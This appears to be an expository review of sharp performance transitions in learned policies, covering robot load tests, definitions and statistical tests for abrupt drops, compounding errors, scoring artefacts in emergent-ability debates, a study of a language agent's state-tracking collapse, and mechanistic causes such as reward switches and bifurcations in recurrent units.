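# Sharp performance transitions in learned policies and their mechanistic explanations

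## Learned policies and the parameters that change their behaviour

A learned policy is a rule, computed by a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Training sets the network's weights, the thousands or millions of numbers that determine what it computes. Learned policies control robots walking over rough ground, fly drones and play video games. Many get worse gradually as conditions get harder. Others work well over a range of some quantity, such as the weight on a robot's back or the speed an operator commands, but a small change beyond that range makes them fail or switch to a different way of doing the task. Such a change in behaviour is called a sharp transition, and the value at which it happens is the threshold value.

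A hypothetical example illustrates the terms. A four-legged robot must carry a load across ten metres of floor. Its engineers trained the policy in simulation with loads of 0 to 10 kg, and they now test it with loads of 0 to 20 kg in 1 kg steps, with 100 runs at each load. The load is the varied parameter, the only quantity that changes between runs. The outcome measure is the share of runs in which the robot gets across. The robot trots with loads up to 8 kg. From 9 kg it crawls, lifting one leg at a time, and still nearly always succeeds. It succeeds in 95 of 100 runs at 13 kg, but in only 10 at 14 kg. There are therefore two sharp transitions, a change of strategy between 8 and 9 kg and a collapse in performance between 13 and 14 kg. Anyone who plotted only the outcome measure against load could easily miss the change of strategy.

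### Policies, returns and the closed loop

About fifty times a second, the robot's network receives an observation consisting of the joint angles, the tilt of the body and the commanded speed. It outputs an action, here a target angle for each joint. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and it ends when the robot arrives, falls or uses up its 30 seconds. The success rate is the share of episodes that meet a criterion the experimenter chooses. In the pick-and-place task of Cowling's *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a robot arm that still holds the ball above the basket when time runs out has failed.

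Return is a more graded measure. At each step the robot earns a number, the reward, and the return adds up the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in fifteen steps and 0.84 to one that takes seventeen.

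Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights through trial and error over many episodes to raise the expected return. Imitation learning uses no reward and instead trains the network to match the recorded actions of an expert performing the task. *LeRobot* (2026) points out that engineers then don't have to design a reward and avoid much of the risk of letting a robot explore.

Either way, the finished policy works in a closed loop. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which each action affects what the sensors pick up next. An image classifier that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph, but a robot's mistakes change what it observes next. If a heavier load tips the robot's body two degrees further forward, the next observation includes the tilt and the next action responds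 to it. That response may restore balance, or it may come late and make the following step worse. A change in either the network or its surroundings can therefore change the policy's performance.

### Testing one network, or training many

There are two quite different experiments behind plots that look much the same.

In a test of a single network, engineers freeze the weights and vary some aspect of the task, the body or the command. The invented robot's load test is of this type, as is a real test in *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where one trained policy made 200 simulated jumps at target heights from 0.5 to 1.2 m. Training had covered 0.6 to 1.1 m. The robot came within 0.1 m of every target up to 1.1 m and of 91% of targets overall, so all the failures were at targets above 1.1 m. With evenly spaced targets, roughly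 three in five of the jumps above that height failed.

In a comparison of training conditions, the engineers vary something before or during training, such as the mix of data, the size of the network, how much past input it can use, or how long training lasts. Each value yields a different network. The makers of the load-carrying robot might train one policy with loads up to 5 kg, another with loads up to 6 kg, and so on, and test them all at 12 kg. The plot again has kilograms along the bottom and arrivals up the side, but a jump between two neighbouring points now means that two training runs ended in different solutions, not that a single robot crossed a threshold.

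Cowling's experiment is of this second type. He trained a policy called ACT, which predicts a sequence of future actions at once, on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 recorded demonstrations. The arm succeeded in 1 of 40 episodes with 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 with 100. These two figures alone don't show a sharp transition, because they span an eightfold increase in data. Cowling gave every network the same number of training steps, so the networks with 200 demonstrations saw each frame about 17 times less often than those with 12. The amount of repetition therefore changed along with the amount of data, and he warns that under-training could explain why a curve flattens or falls at the largest dataset sizes.

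The distinction matters even more to researchers studying a network's internals. In a single network, they can compare the same units just below and just above the threshold. If the networks were trained separately, they must first establish which parts correspond, because unit 37 in one network has no particular relation to unit 37 in another.

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In training, it determines such things as the initial weights and the order in which examples arrive. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) isolated the seed's effect on a simulated drone that learns to hover. Five training runs with the same seed produced identical networks, each with a return of 18.43. Five runs that differed only in their seeds produced five different networks, whose returns averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27.

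A comparison of training conditions therefore needs several seeds at every value. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning under safety constraints, the 95% confidence interval averaged over tasks was about ±90% of the mean score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With intervals as wide as the first, a jump between two points with two seeds each could easily be luck. Testing a single network removes variation between seeds, but not the noise of the test itself. When Cowling ran the same network twice on the same ten placements, the two scores differed by an average of 2 successes out of 10.

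### Layers, activations and memory

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A unit's output for a given input is its activation, and a layer's activations form a vector. The weights usually stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every observation, fifty times a second in the invented robot. The activations are therefore the natural place to look for whatever differs between 13 and 14 kg.

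That robot has no scale on its back. A single set of joint angles will not give the load away either, since bent knees could mean a heavy box or a recent landing. The recent past is more informative: a knee that keeps sagging below its target angle is carrying something. A recurrent network can use that history because it passes some of its activations forward in time. In the simplest version,

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U o_t),$$

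where $o_t$ is the current observation, $W$ and $U$ are weights, $f$ is the simple function just described, and $h_t$ is the hidden state. As Murphy notes, the hidden state comes to summarise the observations so far.

Two papers study what the summary contains. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that the hidden state tracks how the expected return would change if the situation changed slightly. They tested training based on this idea on simulated humanoids, among other tasks. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that the hidden states of fully trained policies settle into repeating cycles while the policy interacts with its environment. The paper analyses the hidden state and environment as one joint system, as the closed loop would suggest. On this view, a walking rhythm could arise from the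 network and its environment together.

### What happens, why it pays, and what produces it

"Why does the robot start to crawl at 9 kg?" can be read as several different questions, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Engineers can describe the transition from the policy's behaviour alone. With enough runs and a definition of sharpness, they can determine the load at which the gait changes, how suddenly it changes, and which gait replaces which.

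A functional explanation says why the new behaviour earns more reward under the training objective. Suppose the invented robot received a reward of 1 for arriving and nothing otherwise, with a discount of 0.99 per second. Arriving would be worth 0.86 after a 15-second trot and 0.78 after a 25-second crawl. If the crawl never ends in a fall, trotting has the higher expected reward only when fewer than about one trot in ten does. If the risk of falling at a trot rises from 8% at 8 kg to 11% at 9 kg, the better gait changes from trotting to crawling between those two loads.

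*DeepTransition* (2023) offers a functional explanation of gait changes in four-legged robots under learned control. It proposes that as these robots speed up, they change gait to avoid falls. Of the criteria it compares, which include energy use and peak forces, only fall avoidance improved after the change on both flat ground and ground with gaps. In *AllGaits*, Bellegarda, Shafiee and Ijspeert (2024) instead worked out which gait uses the least energy at each speed, and found that different gaits do best on other measures, such as joint acceleration. Functional explanations can therefore have rivals too, because a gait can have several benefits at once, and showing that it has one of them does not establish that this is why training produced it.

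Functional explanations also have limits. The reward plays no part after training, and the robot need not calculate the risk of a fall. Imitation learning trains the robot to match the demonstrator, so it might crawl at 9 kg merely because the expert did. The collapse at 14 kg has no function, because that load is outside the range used in training and the robot's behaviour there was never scored.

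A mechanistic explanation of the change identifies the components inside the network that produce it and what each of them computes. In the robot, for example, a certain combination of hidden-state activations might grow as the knees sag further and, past some level, suppress the units that keep diagonal legs in step. Researchers search for such a combination with probes, which are small models that predict a quantity from activations, and check its role by removing or replacing the activations in it.

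*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) studies agents whose reward depends on a hidden state that they never observe directly. The experimenters took seven policies with extra training to represent that state and edited their hidden activations along the direction that encoded it. These edits shifted actions toward the predicted ones far more than equally large edits in random directions did. High reward alone was a poor indicator of whether an agent had learned the state. The edits provide mechanistic evidence about one variable, but explaining a transition would also require linking such a variable to the threshold at which the transition occurs.

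Sometimes the cause of a sharp transition lies outside the network. The jumping robot failed at the top of its range because its motors reached their torque limit, which would have happened even if the network's commands had been flawless. The load-carrying robot's collapse at 14 kg could have a similar cause, so its engineers should check the motor currents before they examine any activations.

### Why abrupt change matters for safety

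When engineers test a policy, they assume that conditions close to the tested ones will give similar results, but this assumption fails at a sharp transition. Even ten thousand runs of the robot at loads up to 13 kg would make the engineers more certain only about loads in that range.

*ASTER* (2026) trained a policy to fly a drone that carries a weight on a cable, varying both the weight and the cable length by up to 20% in either direction. Within that range, the policy succeeded at a high rate whichever of the two changed. In tests with changes of up to 40%, success stayed above 80% for every change in weight and stayed high with a shorter cable, but it dropped drastically with a cable 40% longer. The paper attributes the drop to the physics of the longer cable, which is harder to swing and more likely to catch in the propellers, so the drop is not evidence of a switch inside the network.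 Still, the results within the 20% range gave no indication that cable length was the riskier parameter.

Performance does not always drop sharply at the edge of the training range. In *SOMA* (2026), a four-legged robot trained on boxes of 6 to 10 kg moved 12 kg boxes of intermediate shape to their targets 90.3% of the time, and tall, narrow ones 82% of the time. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot trained with two loose boxes on its back had a mean success rate of 0.875 with two boxes and 0.825 with three, a difference of two runs in forty. In simulation, the humanoid in *TACT-ful* (2026) did worse, with 50% success at 15 kg of added weight and about 37% at 20 kg.

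Testing at only two loads cannot show whether performance falls gradually or abruptly, however, and real load tests are often this coarse. *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) uses added loads of about 2.5, 3.8 and 5.9 kg, all beyond the 1.7 kg that training covered. A threshold between the upper two could lie anywhere in a gap of about 2 kg. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026), which varies how much state an agent must track, is designed to find sharp drops, but it too can only place the boundary between tested points.

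Finer grids help, but nobody can test every combination of load, floor and cable, so a mechanistic explanation might be worth the effort. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, stress that two networks with identical behaviour in tests may compute it in radically different ways, one robust and one brittle. Two load-carrying robots could perform identically up to 13 kg and differently at 14 kg. Suppose the engineers found that the load signal in one robot's hidden state stops rising at 13 kg, and that this causes the collapse. They might then be able to predict trouble from anything that drives the signal to its maximum, perhaps a 10 kg box strapped on too far back, before any robot had fallen over. Barez and colleagues also caution that an analysis may find one pathway and miss others that contribute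 to the same behaviour, in which case the engineers' prediction would fail.

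## What counts as a sharp transition

Engineers test a policy at only a handful of loads or commanded speeds, and the success rate they measure at each one partly reflects chance. A definition of a sharp transition has to work with such data.

### A definition for tested values

In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai define a transition by comparing neighbouring tested values. The experimenter picks a high success rate β, a low success rate α and a minimum drop δ. Let $\hat p(s)$ be the share of runs that succeed at the value $s$, and let $s^-$ be the tested value just before $s$. With everything else fixed, the threshold value is the smallest $s$ at which

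$$\hat p(s^-) \ge \beta, \qquad \hat p(s) \le \alpha, \qquad \hat p(s^-) - \hat p(s) \ge \delta.$$

With β = 0.8, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, the invented robot's threshold value is 14 kg, because it succeeded in 95% of runs at 13 kg and 10% at 14 kg. The third condition is redundant here, since any fall from at least 80% to at most 20% is at least 60 points. It matters only when δ is larger than β − α.

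The same conditions can identify a change of strategy if we replace the success rate with the share of runs that use the old strategy. If the robot trots in 97% of runs at 8 kg and in 4% at 9 kg, the threshold value for the gait is 9 kg. This requires first sorting the runs into trots and crawls, preferably by a rule written down before the test, such as one based on how many feet touch the ground at once.

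The definition depends heavily on the spacing of the tested values. Suppose the engineers had tested the robot every 100 g between 13 and 14 kg and found that success fell by eight or nine points with each step. No two neighbouring loads would then meet the conditions, although the robot is the same. Conversely, a policy that declines evenly from 95% with no load to 10% at 20 kg would meet them if the engineers had tested only those two loads. The width of the transition, meaning the interval over which success falls from β to α, is therefore also worth reporting and comparing with the whole range tested. A 1 kg width in a 20 kg range is sharp by most standards. No natural line separates a sharp transition from a steep smooth curve, but knowing the width lets readers judge for themselves.

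Physicists define a phase transition more strictly. The density of water changes abruptly when it boils, but in theory a true jump exists only in a system of infinitely many particles, an idealisation known as the thermodynamic limit. In a finite system the change spreads over a small range, which narrows as the system grows. Physicists can therefore compare systems of different sizes to tell a phase transition from a curve that is merely steep. Song and Cai use the physicists' vocabulary but don't claim a transition in this strict sense or estimate critical exponents, the numbers that describe how a system behaves close to its critical point. The steepness of a drop also isn't enough to identify its cause. A steep drop may come from a bifurcation, which is a change in the number or stability of the states a system settles into, and it may show hysteresis, which means that the threshold depends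 on the direction of change, but neither is necessary.

### Testing for a drop of more than 30 points

A modest drop can look like a collapse if the runs before it were lucky and the runs after it unlucky. To guard against this, Song and Cai test the hypothesis that the true drop between two neighbouring settings is 30 points or less, and reject it only if the observed drop would be very improbable if the hypothesis were true.

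A simple normal approximation shows how the test works. With success rates $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ from $n_1$ and $n_2$ runs,

$$z = \frac{(\hat p_1 - \hat p_2) - 0.30}{\sqrt{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)/n_1 + \hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)/n_2}}.$$

The numerator is how far the measured drop exceeds 30 points, and the denominator is the typical size of the error in that measurement. If the true drop were exactly 30 points, z would exceed 2.33 in about one in a hundred experiments, so 2.33 is the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 1% level.

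Suppose success falls from 80% to 35%, with 100 runs at each setting. The numerator is 0.15, the denominator about 0.062 and z about 2.4, so the drop passes the test. If success falls only to 38%, z is about 1.9 and the drop fails, because an observed drop of 42 points is too small to establish a true drop of more than 30 with this many runs. Starting from 80%, an observed drop must be about 50 points to pass with 50 runs per setting, but only about 35 points with 1,000.

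The approximation breaks down for the largest drops. If all 100 runs succeed at one setting and all 100 fail at the next, the denominator is zero. Song and Cai use the Miettinen–Nurminen score test, which avoids this by calculating the denominator from the pair of success rates that best fits the data among all pairs exactly 30 percentage points apart. Here those rates are 65% and 35%, and the statistic is about 10.

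Testing enough neighbouring pairs will eventually produce a pass by chance, and a four-by-four grid has 24 such pairs. Song and Cai report that their main drops remain significant after two standard corrections for this, including the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% significance threshold by the number of tests.

A drop can pass this test without meeting the definition. The fall from 80% to 35% passes, but the policy has not collapsed, because its 35% success rate is well above an α of 0.2.

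### Errors that compound

When a policy must get many steps right in a row, a small drop in per-step reliability can cause a large drop in overall success. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins the run, then a run of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. Over 40 steps, lowering $p$ from 0.99 to 0.95 lowers the success rate from 67% to 13%, without an abrupt change at any step.

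*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of long tasks in large language models, uses this relationship to ask how long a task a model can complete. The number of steps at which success falls to one half is

$$H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p},$$

which is about 3 steps when $p$ is 0.80, 13 when it is 0.95 and 69 when it is 0.99. Small gains in reliability therefore bring large gains in length once reliability is already high.

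Compounding can make a curve only so steep. If the failure rate per step is small and doubles from one tested value to the next, a success rate of $P$ falls to about $P^2$. However many steps the task has, that drop is at most about 25 points, from 50% to 25%. A drop of more than 30 points between neighbouring values therefore requires the failure rate to more than double.

This allows a rough check on any reported collapse. If the invented robot needs 40 strides to cross the floor, 95% success at 13 kg means that it falls on about 0.13% of strides, and 10% success at 14 kg means that it falls on about 5.6%. One extra kilogram raises the risk per stride more than fortyfold, so a slight worsening of each stride cannot explain the collapse. Something in the network, the motors or the way the robot balances must change a great deal between the two loads.

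The check is less decisive when the varied parameter also makes the task longer. If the failure rate per step and the number of steps both double, success falls from $P$ to about $P^4$. The drop can reach 47 points, from 63% to 16%, which would pass the 30-point test with 100 runs per setting. Experimenters who want to rule out compounding should keep the number of steps the same, or at least report it. *LEAD* (2026) studies puzzles of this kind, in which difficulty grows mainly with the number of steps and hardly at all with the complexity of each step. It attributes failures more to mistakes in carrying out a plan than to bad plans, and finds that larger models make fewer mistakes per step but that their errors still compound.

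Real policies also violate the formula's assumptions. A walking robot often recovers from a bad stride, and language models can correct their mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also finds that language models' accuracy per step does not stay constant over a long task. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes one reason for this, which is that a model's earlier outputs, including its errors, become part of its input.

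The same paper reports that a language model kept an exact record through 196 dependent tool calls while it computed MD5, a checksum that anyone can verify bit by bit. To have even odds of completing 196 independent steps, a model would need to get each step right 99.65% of the time. The experimenters made the arithmetic more reliable by having the model repeat each basic calculation and taking the most common answer. If single answers are wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is wrong about 0.7% of the time, and success over 40 steps rises from 13% to about 75%. A threshold that comes from compounding should therefore shift substantially when each step becomes more reliable.

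### Jumps that come from the scoring

Sometimes a policy's behaviour changes smoothly and only the score jumps. The best-known dispute about this concerns separately trained language models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the apparent jumps came from the researchers' choice of measure.

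Suppose a model must write a five-digit answer and scores a point only if all five digits are right. If its accuracy per digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90% as models get larger, the share of perfect answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. The smaller models seem to lack the ability, although their accuracy per digit improves just as steadily as that of the large ones. The jump comes from multiplying the per-digit accuracies, and it disappears if someone scores the same answers digit by digit. Errors can also compound over a walking robot's strides, but if the robot falls on its twelfth stride, scoring the attempt differently doesn't change the fall.

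Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reported that Schaeffer also produced an apparent jump in a vision model by applying similarly harsh measures, although nobody had claimed emergent abilities for such models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the contrast between accuracy that jumps and underlying probabilities that change smoothly.

Robot tests can have the same problem because most of them use a pass mark. The jumping robot described earlier had to come within 0.1 m of its target height. A robot that can jump no higher than 1.05 m would pass with a target of 1.14 m and fail with one of 1.16 m. Its success rate would drop sharply between those targets because of the tolerance the experimenters chose, even though it jumped equally high both times.

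Later work has found jumps that remain when the scoring is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested networks saved at intermediate points in training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. It compared accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability assigned to the correct answer and the Brier score, which sums the squared gaps between the assigned probabilities and the truth. All three began to improve at about the same point, once the network's error in predicting its training text had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, cites another example from Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. They found one transition as model size changed and another as the proportions of the mix changed, and both also appeared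 in a continuous measure of error.

Pass/fail scoring can therefore produce jumps, but it does not explain all of them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer and his co-authors accepted that some real discontinuities might exist and encouraged researchers to look for them inside the networks. The survey also reports a broader objection from Krakauer and colleagues, who hold that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can establish whether an ability is emergent in the technical sense. They say researchers must identify a simpler internal mechanism that explains the behaviour to establish that.

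A graded measure is not always the better one, however. As the load increases, a robot may lean a little further at every stride until it passes the angle from which it cannot recover, and then it falls. The lean grows smoothly, but the fall is a real event and the one the robot's owner cares about, so it makes sense to plot both. If the graded measure also jumps at the threshold value, the behaviour itself has changed abruptly. If it changes steadily through that value, the jump comes from a limit, and the next step is to find out whether that limit is physical or part of the scoring.

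### Averages that hide two groups

When each point on a plot is a separately trained network, a jump may also reflect which random seeds the experimenters used. For example, training might produce two sorts of load-carrying robot: good ones, which cross the floor in 95% of runs, and bad ones, which cross it in 10%. If 60% of seeds produce a good robot with one training mix and 40% do with the next, the average success rate falls only from 61% to 44%, but the most common result falls from 95% to 10%. An experimenter who trains one network per mix has a 36% chance of getting a good robot from the first mix and a bad one from the second, and would then report a drop of 85 percentage points.

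*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) argues that this happens with language models. On some tasks, networks of the same size but with different seeds split into a successful group and a failing group. The share of successful networks grows gradually with size. But a plot based on one or a few seeds tends to follow the most common result, which jumps when the successful group becomes the larger of the two. Using the same seed at every size does not help, because the starting weights it produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those at another.

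*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied five language models, from 14 million to 410 million weights, each trained from ten different initialisations. It links sudden gains during training to when a network learns which parts of its input to attend to for the task. This evidence suggests that the odds of success change gradually, but the difference between successful and failing networks is real and has a cause inside the network. The survey notes that the two groups remain visible even under graded measures.

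The average can also mislead in the opposite way. An average of 61% describes none of the robots in the example, but a reader might take it to mean that the policy works a little more often than not. Plotting each seed as a separate dot avoids both mistakes.

The test runs of a single network can fall into groups in the same way. If a robot succeeds in half its runs at a given load, each run may have an even chance of success, or the robot may always succeed on carpet and always fall on tiles. In the second case, each floor has its own sharp threshold, and averaging over floors makes the transition look more gradual.

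### Song and Cai's planning agent

Song and Cai tested a language agent, a program in which a single language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result as text. They wanted to know whether such agents get gradually worse as a task becomes more complicated or perform steadily until they suddenly lose track.

Three simulated environments record the true state of the world at every step. In StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers to complete a series of subgoals. In GraphNav, it finds its way through rooms whose doors depend on keys and switches. In ToolDAG, it runs software tools, some of which need the outputs of others. The tasks vary in state size, which is the number of things to keep track of, and state dependency, which is the number of conditions that must hold before a step can succeed. In StatefulPuzzle, a state size of 5 means two rooms,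 one container and two items, while 40 means eight rooms, twelve containers and twenty items.

The main grid combines state sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 with dependencies of 1, 2, 4 and 6. Each of the 16 combinations gets 100 runs of at most 40 steps. At every step, the model receives separate requests to choose an action, update a written record of the world, and check the chosen action, though the check cannot stop the action. The main model is Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, and the comparison model is GPT-4o mini, from 2024. Both are small models, and we can infer little from their thresholds about the strongest models of late 2026.

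On StatefulPuzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in every run at a state size of 5 and in none at 20 or 40. At 10, its success rate fell from 100% with a dependency of one condition to well under half with six. GPT-4o mini still succeeded in 46% of runs at a state size of 20 and a dependency of 1, but it also failed every run at 40. On GraphNav, success fell as state size and dependency increased, and on ToolDAG, higher dependency reduced success even at the smallest state size.

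A finer scan at a dependency of 1 located the drop for Claude Haiku 4.5. All runs succeeded up to a state size of 12. Success then fell to 78% at 13, 52% at 14 and 1% at 15, and stayed at or below 6% for larger sizes. Compounding errors alone are a poor explanation, because if the number of steps stayed the same, the failure rate per step would have had to rise more than sixfold between 14 and 15. That figure is rough, since it rests on 50 runs at one size and 78 at the other.

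The scan also shows that whether a transition counts as sharp depends heavily on the grid and on α and β. With β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, the main grid has a transition at 20, where success drops from 100% to zero. The finer scan has none, because no two neighbouring values span the gap between α and β. GPT-4o mini has no transition at these thresholds in any row of the StatefulPuzzle grid, since its success always passes through an intermediate value as it falls. With β lowered to 0.5, three of its four rows have one, and the finer scan of Claude Haiku 4.5 has one at 15. The width is more informative here. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from perfect to very low success within three units, on a scale that runs from 5 to 40.

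Song and Cai then asked what went wrong first. They compared the agent's written record with the true state and counted the record as failed from the first step where agreement between the two, averaged over the last few steps, fell below one half. They also noted the first action that broke the environment's rules. The table covers failed runs near the drop in which both events occurred.

| Environment | Model | Runs | Record failed first | Same step | Invalid action first |
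|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatefulPuzzle | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82 | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| StatefulPuzzle | GPT-4o mini | 67 | 75% | 24% | 1% |
| GraphNav | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 | 72% | 25% | 3% |
| GraphNav | GPT-4o mini | 61 | 71% | 26% | 3% |
| ToolDAG | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88 | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| ToolDAG | GPT-4o mini | 73 | 73% | 25% | 2% |

The record failed first in 71–78% of these runs, and the median lead was two steps in every row. Averaging makes the record's failure appear later than it was, so the true lead may be longer. This order fits the authors' account, in which the agent acts sensibly on a false picture of the world, but doesn't prove it, because a record can go wrong at any step, while an error in it leads to an invalid action only when the agent relies on the incorrect part.

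Song and Cai had set out to confirm a different pattern. Before collecting their main data, they required the accuracy of the record, the validity of actions and the accuracy of the agent's self-checks all to fall clearly across the drop in success. The results did not meet this requirement, and they based their account on the order of failures instead. This also matters for the scoring question, because these graded measures could have shown that the whole agent changed abruptly along with its pass/fail score.

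The choice of environment also limits the result. Song and Cai ran a pilot with ten runs per level and kept an environment for the main study only if success fell steadily for both models and dropped by at least 20 points between two neighbouring levels. Only StatefulPuzzle qualified. The main study used new runs, so the drop is not a fluke of the pilot. But because StatefulPuzzle was selected for showing a drop, the result can't be used to estimate how common such drops are, and Song and Cai restrict their confirmatory claim to that environment.

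Larger puzzles also have more subgoals, as well as more things to remember. They have three subgoals at a state size of 10 and four at 20, so the number must rise somewhere within the finer scan. If it rises at 15, the extra subgoal could account for part of the collapse.

Puzzles with more subgoals also need more steps, and the agent has only 40. At a state size of 10 and a dependency of 6, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 3 of 25 runs with 40 steps and in 8 of 25 with 80. Song and Cai conclude that the step limit can prevent success but doesn't set the boundary, because success stayed between 0% and 8% in a finer scan from 22 to 55 steps. Their data are too noisy to settle this. In four side experiments, success at the same baseline setting was 8%, 12%, 20% and 40%, a wider spread than the apparent gain from doubling the steps. Repeating the puzzles of size 15 and 20 with a much higher limit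 would test this more directly.

Finally, the "world model" of the title is the written record, text that the language model produces at each step and reads at the next. Song and Cai show which part of the agent's visible procedure tends to fail first, which is useful to anyone building such an agent, who might give it a better memory. But they did not examine activations, so they do not explain the drop mechanistically. The network might represent the state correctly in its activations and still write it down wrongly, or it might never have represented it at all. Outside researchers cannot access the activations of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini. They can access those of Llama-3 70B, but Song and Cai ran that model only through a commercial service, and it was already failing at the smaller state sizes they gave it.

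## Why a small change can have a large effect

At least five causes could produce a collapse like the invented robot's between 13 and 14 kg, and they can look identical on a plot of success against load. Engineers need other evidence to tell them apart, such as whether the return also jumps, how long each failure takes to develop, and whether the robot recovers when the load comes off.

### The best action switches

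Suppose an agent can collect either a reward of 1 after 3 steps or a reward of 5 after 12. With a discount factor γ, the small reward is worth $\gamma^3$ at the start and the large one $5\gamma^{12}$. The two are worth the same when

$$\gamma^3 = 5\gamma^{12}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma = 5^{-1/9} \approx 0.836.$$

At γ = 0.83, the small reward is worth 0.572 and the large one 0.534. At γ = 0.84, they are worth 0.593 and 0.617. Both values rise smoothly with γ, but the large reward becomes the better choice, so an agent trained to maximise its return now makes a trip four times as long.

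The discount factor is a training setting, so this comparison involves separately trained networks. A single frozen network can make the same switch if the distance to the large reward varies instead. With γ fixed at 0.9, the small reward is worth 0.729. The large one is worth 0.750 from 18 steps away and 0.675 from 19, so a well-trained policy that can observe the distance should choose the large reward at 18 steps and the small one at 19.

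The best sign of this cause is that the return does not jump, because the two options are worth the same at the threshold. Only the slope of the best achievable return changes, and in this example it becomes four times as steep as γ rises past the threshold. The trip length does jump, from 3 steps to 12, as does the undiscounted reward, from 1 to 5. Close to the threshold, forcing the agent to take the other option should barely reduce its return. The robot's change from trotting to crawling at 9 kg could well be a switch of this kind, since the robot succeeds nearly every time on both sides of 9 kg, but the collapse at 14 kg could not be, because the return collapses too.

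Many policies also choose partly at random, which makes the switch look more gradual. Suppose the odds of taking the large reward are $e^{\Delta/T}$ to 1, where Δ is its advantage in value and T sets the amount of randomness. As γ goes from 0.83 to 0.84, the share of runs that take the large reward rises from 2% to 92% if T is 0.01, but only from 41% to 56% if T is 0.1.

### A bifurcation

The states or cycles to which a system returns after small disturbances are its attractors, and a bifurcation changes their number or stability as some parameter passes a critical value. A recurrent network with a single unit is enough to produce one:

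$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(w h_t + b).$$

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The weight $w$ sets how strongly the unit feeds back on itself, and $b$ is its input. Training fixes $w$, but $b$ can vary with what the robot observes, such as how far its knees sag.

A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that the update leaves unchanged, so $h^* = \tanh(wh^* + b)$. Near it, each update multiplies a small disturbance by the slope of the update function at $h^*$, which is $w(1 - h^{*2})$. If this slope is between -1 and 1, disturbances die away and the fixed point is an attractor.

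With $b = 0$, zero is always a fixed point, and the slope there is $w$. When $w$ is between 0 and 1, zero is the only attractor. Once $w$ exceeds 1, small disturbances from zero grow, and two new attractors appear, one on each side. These move apart quickly but continuously as $w$ increases, from ±0.17 at $w = 1.01$ to ±0.50 at $w = 1.1$ and ±0.86 at $w = 1.5$.

A jump occurs if $w$ stays at 1.5 and $b$ varies. One of the two attractors vanishes when the slope there reaches 1, which gives

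$$1.5(1 - h^2) = 1, \qquad h = \pm 0.577, \qquad |b| = 1.5 \times 0.577 - \operatorname{artanh}(0.577) \approx 0.21.$$

The network therefore has two attractors when $b$ lies between −0.21 and 0.21, and one outside that range. If the unit starts at the lower attractor and $b$ slowly rises, the activation is still −0.65 at $b = 0.20$. At 0.21, the lower attractor is gone and the activation climbs to 0.92. Returning $b$ to 0.20 does not bring the activation back down, because the upper attractor still exists there. The activation drops only when $b$ falls below −0.21, so the
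 value of $b$ at which it jumps depends on the direction of change, which is called hysteresis.

The width of the range depends on $w$ when $w$ is above 1, and it shrinks to zero at $w = 1$. The bifurcation at that point has codimension 2, meaning that it requires two parameters to take particular values at once. *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) covers bifurcations of this kind.

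A vanishing attractor causes a delay as well as hysteresis. Just past the threshold, the activation moves slowly through the region where the attractor used to be. Starting from −0.65, the unit takes about 70 updates to reach its new state when $b$ is 0.21, but about 15 when $b$ is 0.25. At 50 updates a second, these take about 1.4 and 0.3 seconds, so failures should take longest to develop just past the threshold.

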